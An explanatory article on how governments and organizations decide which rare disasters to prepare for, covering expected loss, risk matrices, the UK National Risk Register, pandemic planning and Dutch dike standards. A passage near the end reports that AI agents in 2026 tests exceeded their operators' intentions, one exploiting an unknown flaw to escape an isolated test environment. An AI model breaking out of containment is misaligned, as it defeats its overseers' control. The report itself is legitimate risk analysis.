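# How organizations decide which unlikely disasters are worth preparing for

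## The decision and the terms it uses

Disaster preparedness is work done in advance to prevent a disaster or limit its damage, such as building flood defences, storing vaccines, holding money in reserve and training staff. Insurers, health agencies and defence ministries all do it, and companies that develop artificial intelligence have begun to do it in recent years. Each can imagine many more disasters than it can prepare for. They therefore practise a kind of triage, the word hospitals use for deciding which patients to treat first, and give some disasters planning money and staff while giving the rest little or nothing.

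The latest edition of the British government's public list of serious national risks has 95 entries, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Preparing for any of them "costs money, even if it is an event that might not happen", in the words of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Report and Recommendations In Brief*, and staff who work on one cannot work on another. Before Covid-19, the British government moved staff from planning for an influenza pandemic to Operation Yellowhammer, its planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. The Department of Health slowed, paused or stopped almost 20 pieces of pandemic work, including plans to ready care homes for severe influenza, according to the BBC's *Report could highlight the impact of Brexit on pandemic*. The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board did not meet for a year. Zawya reported that witnesses told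 the inquiry about the same transfer of resources. Michael Gove, a former cabinet minister, countered that Brexit planning had increased staffing, so the net effect on readiness is in dispute.

AI developers set out their version of this choice in frontier AI safety frameworks, which are published rules on which dangers of their most advanced models they track and how they respond. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Developers have no past AI catastrophes to count, and they cannot track every danger. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, named three areas of danger in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Preparation also uses resources that could go to a company's other work. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face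 breach* (2026).

### Scenarios, probabilities and losses

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? The answers form a table in which each line holds a scenario, its probability and a measure of the damage.

A scenario, in this sense, is a described event with a stated severity. "Flooding" is too vague to plan for. The river-flood scenario in the British register lasts two weeks in a large urban area and cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks, which is enough detail for a planner to start estimating how many generators are needed.

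No such table is ever complete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American analysis of nuclear accidents, had objected that the list of possible scenarios is infinite while any analysis is finite, so the dangerous scenario may be one that nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this but denied that it counted against building reactors, because every alternative to a reactor has unlisted scenarios too. They proposed adding a last line called "other" and estimating its probability like that of any other line, using as evidence the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. Including this line is more honest than leaving it out, but it gives a planner very little to buy or train for.

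In this invented example, an organization faces four scenarios. Scenario A has a 10% chance of happening in any year and would cost £50m. B has a 1% chance and would cost £1bn. C has a 0.1% chance and would cost £20bn. D's yearly chance is best estimated at 0.01%, but could be ten times higher or lower. It would cost £300bn.

A probability means little without a period attached. The British register gives the chance of an accident or natural hazard over five years and the chance of a malicious act over two, because malicious threats change faster. An entry of 5% therefore stands for about 1% a year if the scenario is a flood and about 2.5% a year if it is a cyberattack. To convert, start from the chance of escaping. If an event has a yearly probability *p*, the chance of a year without it is 1 − *p*, and the chance of *n* such years in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. What remains is the chance of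 at least one event:

probability over *n* years = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With a yearly chance of 0.5%, the chance over ten years is 1 − 0.995^10, or about 4.9%. Simply multiplying 0.5% by ten gives nearly the same result, and this shortcut is accurate enough for rare events over short periods, but it is badly wrong over long ones. A yearly chance of 1% comes to about 63% over a century, although multiplication gives 100% and, as Earth Magazine's *The '100-year flood' fallacy* warns, people may assume it is 1%. The formula can also be reversed to find a yearly chance from one over a longer period. The register puts the chance of a pandemic from an unknown pathogen at 5–25% over five years, or roughly 1% to 5.6% a year. These calculations assume that the yearly chance stays the same and that one year does not affect the next, which is a fair approximation for many natural hazards but a poor one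 when the threat is an opponent who learns.

The return period is the inverse of the yearly probability. A flood with a 1% chance each year has a return period of 100 years, and an event with a 0.5% chance is a 1-in-200-year event. The term misleads people into expecting floods at regular intervals. The US Geological Survey's *Floods* points out that a 100-year flood can happen two years in a row, because the first does not lower the chance of the second. The estimated return period also changes when a large flood is added to the record, or when a dam or new suburb alters the river's flow.

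Hydrologists need at least ten years of data to estimate a return period at all, and are more confident with thirty. That is workable for scenario A, since thirty years should contain about three cases. It doesn't work for D, because even a century without D would barely narrow the estimate. The probability of such a century is 99.9% if D's yearly chance is 0.001%, 99% if it is 0.01%, and still about 90% if it is 0.1%. A planner who began unsure which of these estimates was right, a hundredfold range, would still be unsure. Kaplan and Garrick would call the 10% for A a frequency, which a planner can count, and the 0.01% for D a probability in the strict sense, which expresses how confident someone is. They saw no harm in using the second kind, because they argued that there is nothing else to use when data are too scarce.

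C and D are what disaster researchers call high-impact, low-probability events. Pescaroli, McMillan and colleagues (2025), in *Definitions and taxonomy for High Impact Low Probability (HILP) and outlier events*, suggest a rough threshold for "low" of about 2.5% over five years, or about 0.5% a year. Such events have few or no precursors, or their precursors happened when technology and its weak points were different. Organizations often know about these events but don't fund preparation for them, because they lack the money or the will, and may prepare for a similar but milder event instead. For example, Italy's civil protection service plans for a volcanic eruption like the one in 1631 rather than a larger one like that of AD 79, although it gives the larger kind a probability of 1%.

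The last term is expected loss, which is the probability of an event in a given period multiplied by the loss if it happens. B has a 1% chance each year of causing a £1bn loss, so its expected loss is £10m a year. This is an average over a very long run, since the organization loses nothing from B in most years and £1bn in about one year in a hundred.

| Scenario | Chance in a year | Return period | Chance over ten years | Loss | Expected loss a year |
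|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10 years | 65% | £50m | £5m |
| B | 1% | 100 years | 9.6% | £1bn | £10m |
| C | 0.1% | 1,000 years | 1% | £20bn | £20m |
| D | 0.01% (0.001% to 0.1%) | 10,000 years (1,000 to 100,000) | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | £300bn | £30m (£3m to £300m) |

Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" because it gives a rare, ruinous event and a frequent, modest one the same risk whenever the products match. Scenario C has an expected loss of £20m a year, as does a £200m loss with a 10% chance each year. An organization with £1bn in reserve could pay for the £200m loss several times over, but C would ruin it the first time. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to keep the whole table, or a curve that plots the chance of losing at least a given amount. Adding the probabilities of the four scenarios, starting with the largest loss, gives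 a yearly chance of about 0.01% for £300bn, 0.11% for £20bn, 1.11% for £1bn and 11% for £50m.

### The same list under different rules

A planner who ranks by expected loss puts D first, then C, B and A. That order depends on D's yearly chance, which nobody can check. If the chance is below 1 in 15,000, D falls behind C, and if it is below 1 in 60,000, D also falls behind A. Across the range, D's expected loss runs from £3m, which puts it last, to fifteen times C's, which puts it first.

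If the planner gives equal weight to the low, central and high estimates, D's expected loss is the average of £3m, £30m and £300m, or £111m. That is far above the central estimate because the highest estimate contributes £100m of it. The argument over D therefore becomes one about how seriously to take the most pessimistic expert.

A return-period standard avoids that argument. Under a rule to withstand every loss up to 1 year in 200, the organization prepares for whatever has a yearly chance of 0.5% or more. It therefore prepares for A and B but not for C or D. The experts' disagreement about D doesn't change the result, because even their highest estimate is only 0.1%. The drawback is that the rule ignores the size of any loss rarer than the threshold, so it would treat D the same whether it cost £300bn or £300trn. Choosing the threshold also takes judgement. In the 1960s the American government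 based its National Flood Insurance Program on the flood with a 1% yearly chance, because that seemed a fair balance between protecting the public and regulating too strictly, according to USGS's *100-Year flood* (2010).

A precautionary rule requires action against a grave harm before its probability is known. Someone following it starts at the other end of the table, with D, because D is the gravest harm listed and has the least certain probability. Under this rule, the wide range of estimates is no reason to wait.

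In a stress test, the planner sets the probabilities aside and asks only whether the organization would survive C or D. With £25bn in reserve, it would survive C but lose most of its money, and it would not survive D. This is useful information that an expected loss would not reveal. But the test does not rank the disasters or show whether D is likely enough to justify raising another £275bn.

These planners all did the arithmetic correctly. They disagree about how much weight to give a poorly known probability, and about whether an organization should focus on its average losses or on its survival.

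### Ranking risks and ranking preparations

All the rules so far rank disasters. Ranking the preparations an organization could pay for can give a very different order, because spending may barely reduce the largest risk. Kaplan and Garrick argued that no risk is acceptable or unacceptable on its own. If a safer design cost more, they would ask whether the extra money would do more good elsewhere, such as on car safety or drinking water.

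Suppose the organization has £6m a year to spend and one possible measure for each scenario, again with invented figures.

| Measure against | Cost a year | Share of expected loss it removes | Loss avoided a year | Loss avoided per £1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1m | 80% | £4m | £4.00 |
| B | £2m | 50% | £5m | £2.50 |
| C | £3m | 30% | £6m | £2.00 |
| D | £6m | 10% | £3m (£0.3m to £30m) | £0.50 (£0.05 to £5.00) |

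A planner who funds the biggest risk first spends the whole £6m budget on D and avoids £3m of expected loss a year, whereas funding whatever avoids the most loss per pound pays for A, B and C together and avoids £15m. Funding D is better only if its yearly chance is above 0.05%, five times the central estimate. Even with the averaged figure of £111m, which makes D much the largest risk on the list, funding D would avoid a tenth of that, or £11.1m, which is still less than £15m. A planner who believes D is the worst danger the organization faces can therefore still be right to spend the money elsewhere, at least until there is a better measure against D.

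Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, tested how much this matters by simulating budgets divided with different formulas. Simple scores such as probability times impact, which many commercial risk-management products use, achieved as little as 60% of the risk reduction possible for the same money. Ranking by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98–100%. Cox chose conditions that favoured the simple scores, with components that were independent and spread evenly over their range. Real lists of disasters, like the four scenarios, are much more lopsided, so the loss from ranking by size could well be larger in practice. But the simulations assume that planners know what each measure would achieve, which for something like D is about as hard to know as the probability.

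The exception in Cox's results was the very smallest budgets, which cover only a few risks. The same happens in the example if the budget is £2m. A planner who chooses strictly by loss avoided per pound buys the measure against A, which avoids £4m of losses and leaves £1m, too little for any other measure. Spending the full £2m on the measure against B would have avoided £5m.

Cox also assumed that the measures do not interact, but many of the most useful ones do. The UK government keeps national stockpiles and expert response teams because many different emergencies have the same consequences, such as the loss of essential services. Suppose a £6m stockpile cut the loss from each of the four scenarios by 30%. On the central estimates, it would avoid £19.5m a year, more than the separate measures against A, B and C combined. A planner who assessed one scenario at a time would count at most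 £9m of that, the saving for D, and would probably reject the stockpile.

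## Making the list: worst-case scenarios and disease priorities

Every comparison so far began with a finished list of scenarios. If the people who write the list leave a disaster off, it gets no probability or score, and usually no money. Britain publishes a good deal about how it writes its list. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), released on 14 July, is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document that ministries and local emergency planners work from.

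### How a risk gets onto the register

Officials start by asking government departments, scientists, businesses and universities which events could do serious harm on a national scale. Each risk has an owner, usually a department, which must judge how likely the risk is and how much damage it would do. The owner first works with experts to write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes.

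The 2026 edition of the UK Government's *National Risk Register* assumes that a pandemic of an unknown pathogen, "disease X", makes up to half the population ill. The *National Risk Register* (2025) described a pandemic of the same size, in which about 4% of the people who fall ill need hospital care and 2.5% die, or roughly 1.34 million hospital patients and up to 840,000 deaths. The emergency lasts at least nine months, in one wave or several, and the scenario assumes that neither government measures nor changes in people's behaviour slow the disease. Planners can use these figures to work out how much protective equipment to store and how many bodies mortuaries might have to hold.

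The owner then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in five years, or in two years if the cause is malicious. For accidents and natural hazards, the estimate draws on data, models and expert judgement. For attacks, analysts assess the attackers' intent and capability and the vulnerability of their targets. The resulting percentage falls into one of five bands. The top band starts at only 25%, because everything on the register is fairly unlikely.

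The owner scores impact from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, public behaviour and international relations. Officials then combine the scores into one. The 2025 edition gave sample bands for three of the measures.

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 | 1–18 | millions of pounds |
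| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | 17–80 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | 81–400 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | over 1,000 | over 2,000 | tens of billions |

Panels of experts from industry, charities, universities and local government challenge the assessments. They look for weak evidence and for scores that don't match those of similar risks. The government hopes that using outsiders will prevent groupthink. Each score gets a confidence rating, which the 2025 edition showed as lines extending from a dot.

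Finally, officials plot the risks on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against impact. The pandemic is in the top row, with a likelihood of 5–25%. In 2026 the loss of drinking water is in the same box. Officials raised its impact score to 5 after further analysis showed it would disrupt essential services much more than they had expected.

### What the word "reasonable" removes

Owners discard the extreme versions of a risk while writing the scenario, and they score only what remains. An extreme version therefore has no likelihood score for an outside expert to dispute. The published method gives no cut-off for how unlikely a version must be before its owner discards it. Rarity alone cannot be the test, because the register has a band for risks with a likelihood below 0.2%.

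The 2025 edition's two entries for human disease leave a gap of this kind. Its pandemic infects half the country but kills only 2.5% of those who fall ill. Its outbreak of an emerging infectious disease has a fatality rate of up to 25%, but is limited to 2,000 cases on the assumption that containment works. Neither describes a disease that makes half the country ill and kills a quarter of those people, which would cause about 8.4 million deaths. The UK Government came closest when it remarked that failing to contain the smaller outbreak would lead to a large epidemic or a pandemic.

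Leaving out this disease does little harm if its probability is tiny. But it would kill ten times as many people as the listed pandemic, so it would have the same expected loss at a tenth of the probability. If the listed pandemic has a 5% chance over five years, that is 0.5%, which is high enough for the second-lowest band on the register.

It still makes sense to cut the extremes, because almost any hazard has some version that would overwhelm every preparation. If owners wrote those versions down, the entries for flooding, cyberattacks and disease would all end in national collapse, and nobody could use them to decide how many pumps or hospital beds to buy. But people who did not write the scenario may later forget the word "reasonable" and treat a reasonable worst case as the worst that could happen.

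It can also be hard to tell what a likelihood refers to. Historians usually count five respiratory pandemics since 1918 (1918, 1957, 1968, 2009 and Covid-19). Five in 108 years is about 4.6% a year, or 21% over five years, which falls within the register's 5–25% band. But most of these pandemics were far milder than the register's scenario. Even the 1918 influenza killed about 228,000 people in Britain, or roughly 0.5% of the population, whereas the scenario's 840,000 deaths would be about 1.25% today. If only pandemics as bad as 1918 counted, the historical rate would be one in 108 years, or about 4.5% over five years, just below the band. The register seems to pair the likelihood of any pandemic with the death toll of an especially bad one. Officials may have good reasons to think that severe pandemics are now more likely than they used to be, but multiplying the two published numbers could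 overstate the expected loss several times over.

The government also has more than one estimate. The *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) uses reasonable worst-case scenarios too, and covers the same five-year period. It puts the chance of a pandemic of influenza or a novel coronavirus above 25%, according to GB News' *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*. That is one band higher than the register's figure. Both estimates could be right if they refer to pandemics of different severity, but a hospital manager can't tell from the percentages alone.

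### Whether a matrix can rank risks

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Cox, who later ran the simulations of budget formulas, argued that using a risk grid as a ranking can mislead people even when every score is correct.

One of his examples needs only four boxes. Let probability and damage each run from 0 to 1, and divide each scale at 0.5. The grid rates a risk "high" if it is above 0.5 on both scales, "medium" if it is above 0.5 on one, and "low" if it is above 0.5 on neither. Now suppose that worse events are rarer, as they usually are with disasters, and that every risk follows this line:

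probability = 0.75 − damage

A risk with damage of 0.1 has a probability of 0.65, so its expected loss (damage times probability) is 0.065, and the grid rates it medium. A risk with damage of 0.375 has a probability of 0.375, so its expected loss is 0.141, more than twice as large, but the grid rates it low. All along the line, the risks rated low are those with damage between 0.25 and 0.5, and their expected losses are above 0.125. Every risk rated medium has an expected loss below 0.125. A manager who dealt with the medium risks first would get every comparison between the two groups wrong, and would do better choosing at random. Cox described matrices in this situation as "worse than useless".

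The British grid avoids the worst of this because its scales are logarithmic. Each band for likelihood and for deaths is roughly five times the one below it, so a risk that is one band more likely but one band less deadly has about the same expected number of deaths. Smaller errors remain at the edges of the boxes. Suppose, for simplicity, that deaths alone determine the impact score. An event with a 5.1% likelihood and 201 deaths would sit one column to the right of an event with a 4.9% likelihood and 1,000 deaths. It would look like the bigger risk, even though its expected toll is about 10 deaths and the other's is 49.

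The top row causes more trouble because it has no upper limit. This makes the grid least informative about catastrophes, the risks planners most need to tell apart. A disaster that kills 1,001 people gets the same score for deaths as a pandemic that kills 840,000. Cox called this range compression. On the same simplifying assumption, an event with 1,001 deaths and a 5% likelihood would fall in the same box as one with 840,000 deaths and a 25% likelihood, although their expected deaths are 50 and 210,000.

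A single dot on the grid can also hide wide uncertainty. The government's new 2026 entry on a widespread digital outage puts the likelihood between 1% and over 25% and the impact between moderate and catastrophic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. Those ranges cover nine of the grid's 25 boxes. For some sensitive risks, officials publish only a group's average score, which can hide one catastrophic scenario among several modest ones.

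Defenders of the matrix usually say that it helps people communicate. It puts a heatwave, a bank failure and a terrorist attack on one chart, so that a water company and a local council can discuss them in the same terms. The scenarios behind the dots also give everyone the same planning assumptions. The government wants only a representative set of disasters, since planners prepare for the consequences that many disasters share. For this purpose, it matters little whether a flood sits one box above or below a cyberattack, as long as both entries describe how long the power would be off. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review* similarly treats scenarios as a way to judge the scale of an impact and plan in proportion to it. Cox wanted organizations to use matrices with caution and explain the judgements inside them, but he did not demand that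 they abandon them.

This defence is reasonable as long as nobody uses the grid to set priorities. Yet the UK Government tells readers of the 2026 guide that consistent scoring lets them "compare different threats accurately and prioritise their actions". A company that took this advice literally would face all the problems Cox describes, and would rank disasters without considering what its money could do about any of them.

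### The influenza scenario and Covid-19

The most damaging known failure of the British list was its treatment of pandemics. Until 2023, the pandemic scenario described an influenza-like illness. Officials reasoned that any new respiratory disease would spread in much the same way, so a plan for influenza would largely work for the others. The 2017 edition did have a separate entry for emerging infectious diseases, but with an estimate of up to 100 deaths, compared with up to 750,000 from pandemic influenza. Covid-19 was an emerging infectious disease, and by the end of 2023 more than 230,000 people in the UK had died with it.

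The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, in July 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It found it understandable that officials had prioritized influenza, but criticized them for effectively excluding other diseases, even after coronaviruses had caused the SARS and MERS outbreaks elsewhere.

Planning for influenza brought other assumptions. The government's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, held that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading and that trying would waste resources. Planners therefore concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead. They stockpiled influenza antivirals, which do not work against a coronavirus. They did not build a system for large-scale testing and contact tracing, and they gave almost no thought to lockdowns or the damage they would cause. They treated the scenario's large death toll as something to manage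 instead of asking how to prevent it. The inquiry also found that officials had neglected how one risk can worsen another, overlooked vulnerable people, and failed to act on the lessons of pandemic exercises.

Its main recommendation on risk assessment was that the government should assess a wider range of scenarios for each risk, rather than rely on a single reasonable worst-case scenario, and consider how to prevent or reduce an emergency as well as how to respond.

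The government has done some of this. The 2025 pandemic entry added variations for a coronavirus, an enterovirus and a sexually transmitted infection, and listed five routes of transmission for planners to consider, including touch, food and water, and insects. Officials can now revise an entry whenever the evidence changes, without waiting for a new edition of the full assessment. Defence Online (2026) also reported more funding, with around £1bn for health protection under a new pandemic strategy and £1.83bn for a network of national biosecurity centres.

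In 2025, one respiratory scenario still supplied the headline numbers, and the paragraph on variations still described it as an influenza-like illness. The entry for emerging diseases still assumed that containment would succeed, which Covid-19 had proved wrong. According to UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), a House of Lords committee found in November 2026 that the country was "seriously underprepared" for the risks it faces. The committee asked for one national resilience strategy with measurable objectives and regular tests.

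### Choosing which diseases to study

Health agencies face a narrower version of the same problem. They must decide which pathogens deserve vaccines, tests and laboratory time before an epidemic starts. (Governments keep separate lists of pathogens that an attacker might use.)

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) developed the Influenza Risk Assessment Tool after the 2009 influenza pandemic to assess influenza viruses that circulate in animals but do not yet spread easily between people. Experts score each virus from 1 to 10 on ten criteria. Some concern the virus itself, such as how well it binds to cells in the human airway, whether it spreads between laboratory animals and whether antiviral drugs work against it. Others concern human immunity, the severity of the disease, how widespread the virus is among animals and how often people have caught it.

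The agency combines the ten scores twice, to answer two questions. How likely is the virus to start spreading easily between people? And how much harm would it do if it did? The criteria are the same but their order of importance changes. Human infections matter most for the question about emergence, and severity of disease for the one about impact. A formula turns each criterion's rank, *k*, into a weight:

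weight = (1/*k* + 1/(*k* + 1) + … + 1/10) ÷ 10

The top criterion gets about 29% of the total weight, the next gets 19%, and the last gets 1%. A virus that scores 10 on the top criterion and 3 on all the others gets about 5.1 overall. If the 10 is on the bottom criterion instead, the virus gets 3.1. The experts' judgement affects both the scores and the ranking of the criteria, and the ranking can matter more.

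In 2024 the CDC scored an H5N1 bird flu virus from a dairy worker in Texas at about 5.8 for emergence and 6.1 for impact, which the agency considers a moderate risk. An H7N9 bird flu virus had scored higher in 2017, at 6.5 and 7.5, and caused no pandemic in the years that followed. The scores are not estimates of probability, so this doesn't prove the H7N9 score wrong, and a virus that scores 6 is not twice as likely to cause a pandemic as one that scores 3. The CDC uses the scores to decide which viruses to study further and which to develop candidate vaccines for. Developing a candidate vaccine is cheap compared with vaccinating people early, as the American government did against swine flu in 1976.

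The tool keeps likelihood and impact separate and makes experts show their reasoning on each criterion, so its results are easier to challenge than a single verdict would be. Its main weakness is that it can rank only viruses that somebody has already found. The virus behind the 2009 pandemic came from pigs, and no laboratory had a sample of it before it reached people. The tool also covers only influenza.

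After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16 showed how little research existed on some dangerous pathogens, the World Health Organization (WHO) began by listing a handful of diseases that could cause an epidemic and lacked vaccines or treatments. The 2018 list included Ebola, Lassa fever, Nipah, Zika, MERS and SARS. It also added Disease X, which stood for an epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to infect people.

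Disease X has the same limitation as the "other" line that Kaplan and Garrick wanted at the bottom of every risk table. It reminds funders that the list is incomplete but doesn't help laboratories decide what to work on. The WHO addressed this in *Pathogens Prioritization* (2024) by ranking whole families of related pathogens. More than 200 scientists assessed 28 families of viruses and one group of bacteria, which together contain 1,652 pathogens. They rated the risk that each family would cause an international emergency and picked out prototypes, which are members of a family that researchers can study to learn about the rest.

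If a new virus then appears, scientists will probably already understand some of its relatives. Covid-19 is the best evidence that this helps. No list had named the virus that causes it, but researchers had learned from work on MERS how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that makes a good vaccine target, and several Covid-19 vaccines used the same technique within a year.

The drawback is a much longer list, with more than 30 priority pathogens plus the prototypes, whereas the WHO's short list had fewer than ten entries. Funders still have to choose among them, and the ratings do not show where an extra pound of research funding would achieve the most. A family-based list also protects poorly against a pathogen from a family that the scientists rated low. Still, a wrong guess within a family does less damage than the British influenza plan's did, because planners who prepare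 for one coronavirus will have learned something useful if a different one emerges.

### AI as a chronic risk

The UK Government lists acute risks, which are events such as floods and attacks that call for an emergency response, separately from chronic risks, which do their damage gradually over years. It classes the "evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as a chronic risk, alongside climate change and resistance to antibiotics.

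The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 chronic risks but does not plot them on a grid of probability and impact, because officials judged that such estimates work less well for problems so widespread and long-lasting. Instead, they gathered evidence, held workshops about possible futures and mapped how the risks might worsen one another. Much of the AI entry suits this approach, since job losses, biased decisions and growing distrust of the media have no starting date. But the entry also links AI to sudden events, including cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons.

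None of the 89 risks in the 2025 register was an AI emergency. Nor is one among the additions that the government highlighted in 2026, which include:

- cyberattacks on water systems and data infrastructure
- a failure of digital resilience, like the global IT outage of July 2024
- interference in democracy
- disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the gas network

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. A Cabinet Office minister pointed to the chronic list in reply (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). He added that the technology department's own AI risk register includes loss of control.

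The classification matters in practice because hospitals and local councils can use an acute entry, but not a chronic one, to see how long an emergency might last, how many people it might affect and what they would need to respond. The government has partly addressed this and now requires the owners of acute risks to show how chronic risks could contribute to them. A criminal gang's use of AI to attack a power company would therefore come under the existing cyberattack entries. Damage that an AI system caused without anyone intending it is harder to classify, because the method for malicious risks starts from an attacker's intent and there may be no attacker. The method for accidents relies heavily on data, and there is very little on accidents of this kind.

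The gap became more obvious in 2026. During the summer, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) went beyond their operators' intentions in several tests. One used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told Parliament that existing security measures combined with thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. He also said the government had committed £115m to two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build its ability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on how to handle such incidents, warning that a major one could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are set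 up to handle.

A risk can evidently get money without being listed as an acute risk on the public register. General preparations would also help, since a hospital needs backup power whether a storm or an AI agent has cut off the electricity. But generators and emergency stockpiles do not help anyone find and shut down hundreds of agents running on computers in several countries. That takes people with specific skills and the legal authority to act, and a decision in advance about who is in charge. Writing a scenario forces the risk's owner to settle these details.

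The government plans for Disease X without knowing which pathogen will cause the next pandemic. It assumes a number of people who will fall ill and plans for the care they would need. An AI scenario could likewise assume how many systems the agents had reached, how long they had gone unnoticed and which services had failed. Its likelihood would be much harder to estimate, because no AI catastrophe has happened, while five pandemics in a century give some guide to the next one. The scenario could still go on the register, where the likelihood of a digital outage is already given as anywhere from 1% to over 25%.

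## Expected value: comparing the cost of protection with the loss avoided

After listing possible disasters, a planner still has to decide how much to spend on each one. In scenarios A to D, every measure was a single purchase at a fixed price, but most protection can be bought in larger or smaller amounts. Engineers can make a dike slightly higher, and a government can reserve a few more vaccine production lines. For choices like these, economists use the rule that spending should continue until the next pound of protection would prevent less than a pound of expected loss. The first pounds usually prevent the most loss, so stopping there gives the lowest total of protection costs and remaining expected losses.

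### How high to build a dike

On 1 February 1953 the North Sea broke through the dikes in the south-west of the Netherlands. The flood killed more than 1,800 people and caused 1.5 to 2 billion guilders of damage. The government appointed a commission to prevent a repeat, and the commission asked mathematicians in Amsterdam for help. *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (Van Dantzig, 1956) sets out their method.

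Engineers had traditionally built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record. But tide records from Hook of Holland, near Rotterdam, gave no sign of an upper limit on flood heights, although the yearly chance of a flood roughly halved with every 21–25 cm of height. Since no dike could be perfectly safe, van Dantzig looked for the dike height that would minimize the cost of building plus the expected cost of floods.

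Suppose that raising a dike costs *k* per metre and that a flood would cause a loss of *L*. The yearly chance of a flood is now *p*₀, and raising the dike by *h* metres multiplies it by e^(−α*h*), where α measures how quickly extra height reduces the danger. The expected loss is then *p*₀e^(−α*h*)*L* a year. If money earns interest at a yearly rate δ, a fund equal to the yearly expected loss divided by δ would cover it indefinitely. So:

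total cost = *kh* + *p*₀e^(−α*h*)*L*/δ

Extra height adds *k* per metre to the first part. It reduces the second part by α*pL*/δ per metre, where *p* is the chance of a flood at the height already reached. The total is lowest where these two amounts are equal, which gives:

best yearly flood probability = *k*δ/(α*L*)

The starting danger, *p*₀, has dropped out. It affects how much the engineers must build but not how safe the finished dike should be.

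Take an invented dike where *k* is €200m, δ is 2%, α is 3 per metre and *L* is €20bn. The top of the fraction is €4m and the bottom is €60bn, so the best probability is about 0.0067% a year, or 1 in 15,000. If the present chance of a flood is 1 in 100, the options look like this:

| Height added | Yearly flood probability | Building cost | Fund for future losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1 in 100 | €0 | €10,000m | €10,000m |
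| 1 m | 1 in 2,000 | €200m | €498m | €698m |
| 1.5 m | 1 in 9,000 | €300m | €111m | €411m |
| 1.67 m | 1 in 15,000 | €334m | €67m | €401m |
| 2 m | 1 in 40,000 | €400m | €25m | €425m |
| 3 m | 1 in 810,000 | €600m | €1m | €601m |

The first centimetre costs €2m and avoids almost €300m in expected losses. At 1.67 m, another centimetre still costs €2m but avoids only €2m in expected losses, so the engineers should stop there.

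Mistakes in the estimates change the best dike height surprisingly little. If a flood would really cost €40bn, the best flood probability halves to 1 in 30,000, but reaching it takes only another 23 cm of dike, which costs €46m. This matters because van Dantzig had only rough estimates for most of his figures. He used cautious values and settled on about 6 m as a safe height for central Holland.

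He also acknowledged the calculation's limits. He found it hard to see why the safety of later generations should depend so heavily on the interest rate at one haphazardly chosen moment. He also had no good way to value lives. Doubling the loss to allow for deaths implied a sum per life that he thought too high for a general standard, but any sum that seemed acceptable would barely have changed the height. He concluded that the authorities, not scientists, should choose the multiplier for the loss. He questioned the use of expected loss itself, because a country may not face enough comparable disasters for its losses to average out.

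### The standards the Netherlands adopted

Dutch law eventually set fixed standards for dikes, much as regulators do for insurers' capital. A 1996 act required the dikes around the most populous part of the coast to withstand a water level with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000. The standard was 1 in 4,000 for some other coastal areas and 1 in 1,250 along much of the great rivers.

The invented dike's 1 in 15,000 is close to the strictest of these. A dike built to the 1-in-10,000 standard would be about 14 cm lower. With the same building costs and interest rate, the formula justifies a standard of 1 in 10,000 where a flood would cost about €13bn, and 1 in 1,250 where it would cost about €1.7bn. The comparison is loose because the legal figures are probabilities of water levels, while the formula uses probabilities of floods. A dike may survive a higher level than it was designed for if it is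 well built, or fail at a lower one if its foundations are weak.

A more serious problem is that van Dantzig's solution returned the dike to the same flood probability after each round of building, even though the country behind it was growing richer. Eijgenraam later called the solution "both incomplete and wrong" for this reason in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*. The best flood probability multiplied by the loss from a flood equals *k*δ/α, or €1.3m a year for the invented dike, however much property stands behind it. If the property doubles in value, the flood probability should therefore halve. *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (2009) recommends keeping the expected yearly loss within a fixed range, under certain conditions, and letting the probability fall as the economy grows.

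In 2008 a second commission cited economic and population growth to argue for flood protection standards at least ten times as strict everywhere, which would have cost an estimated €11.5bn. *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* reports a cost-benefit analysis that supported stricter standards in only three regions. Kind's *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* likewise found a good case for more protection along the Rhine and Meuse, while many coastal standards already looked rather high. In both analyses, varying the uncertain figures did not change the conclusions.

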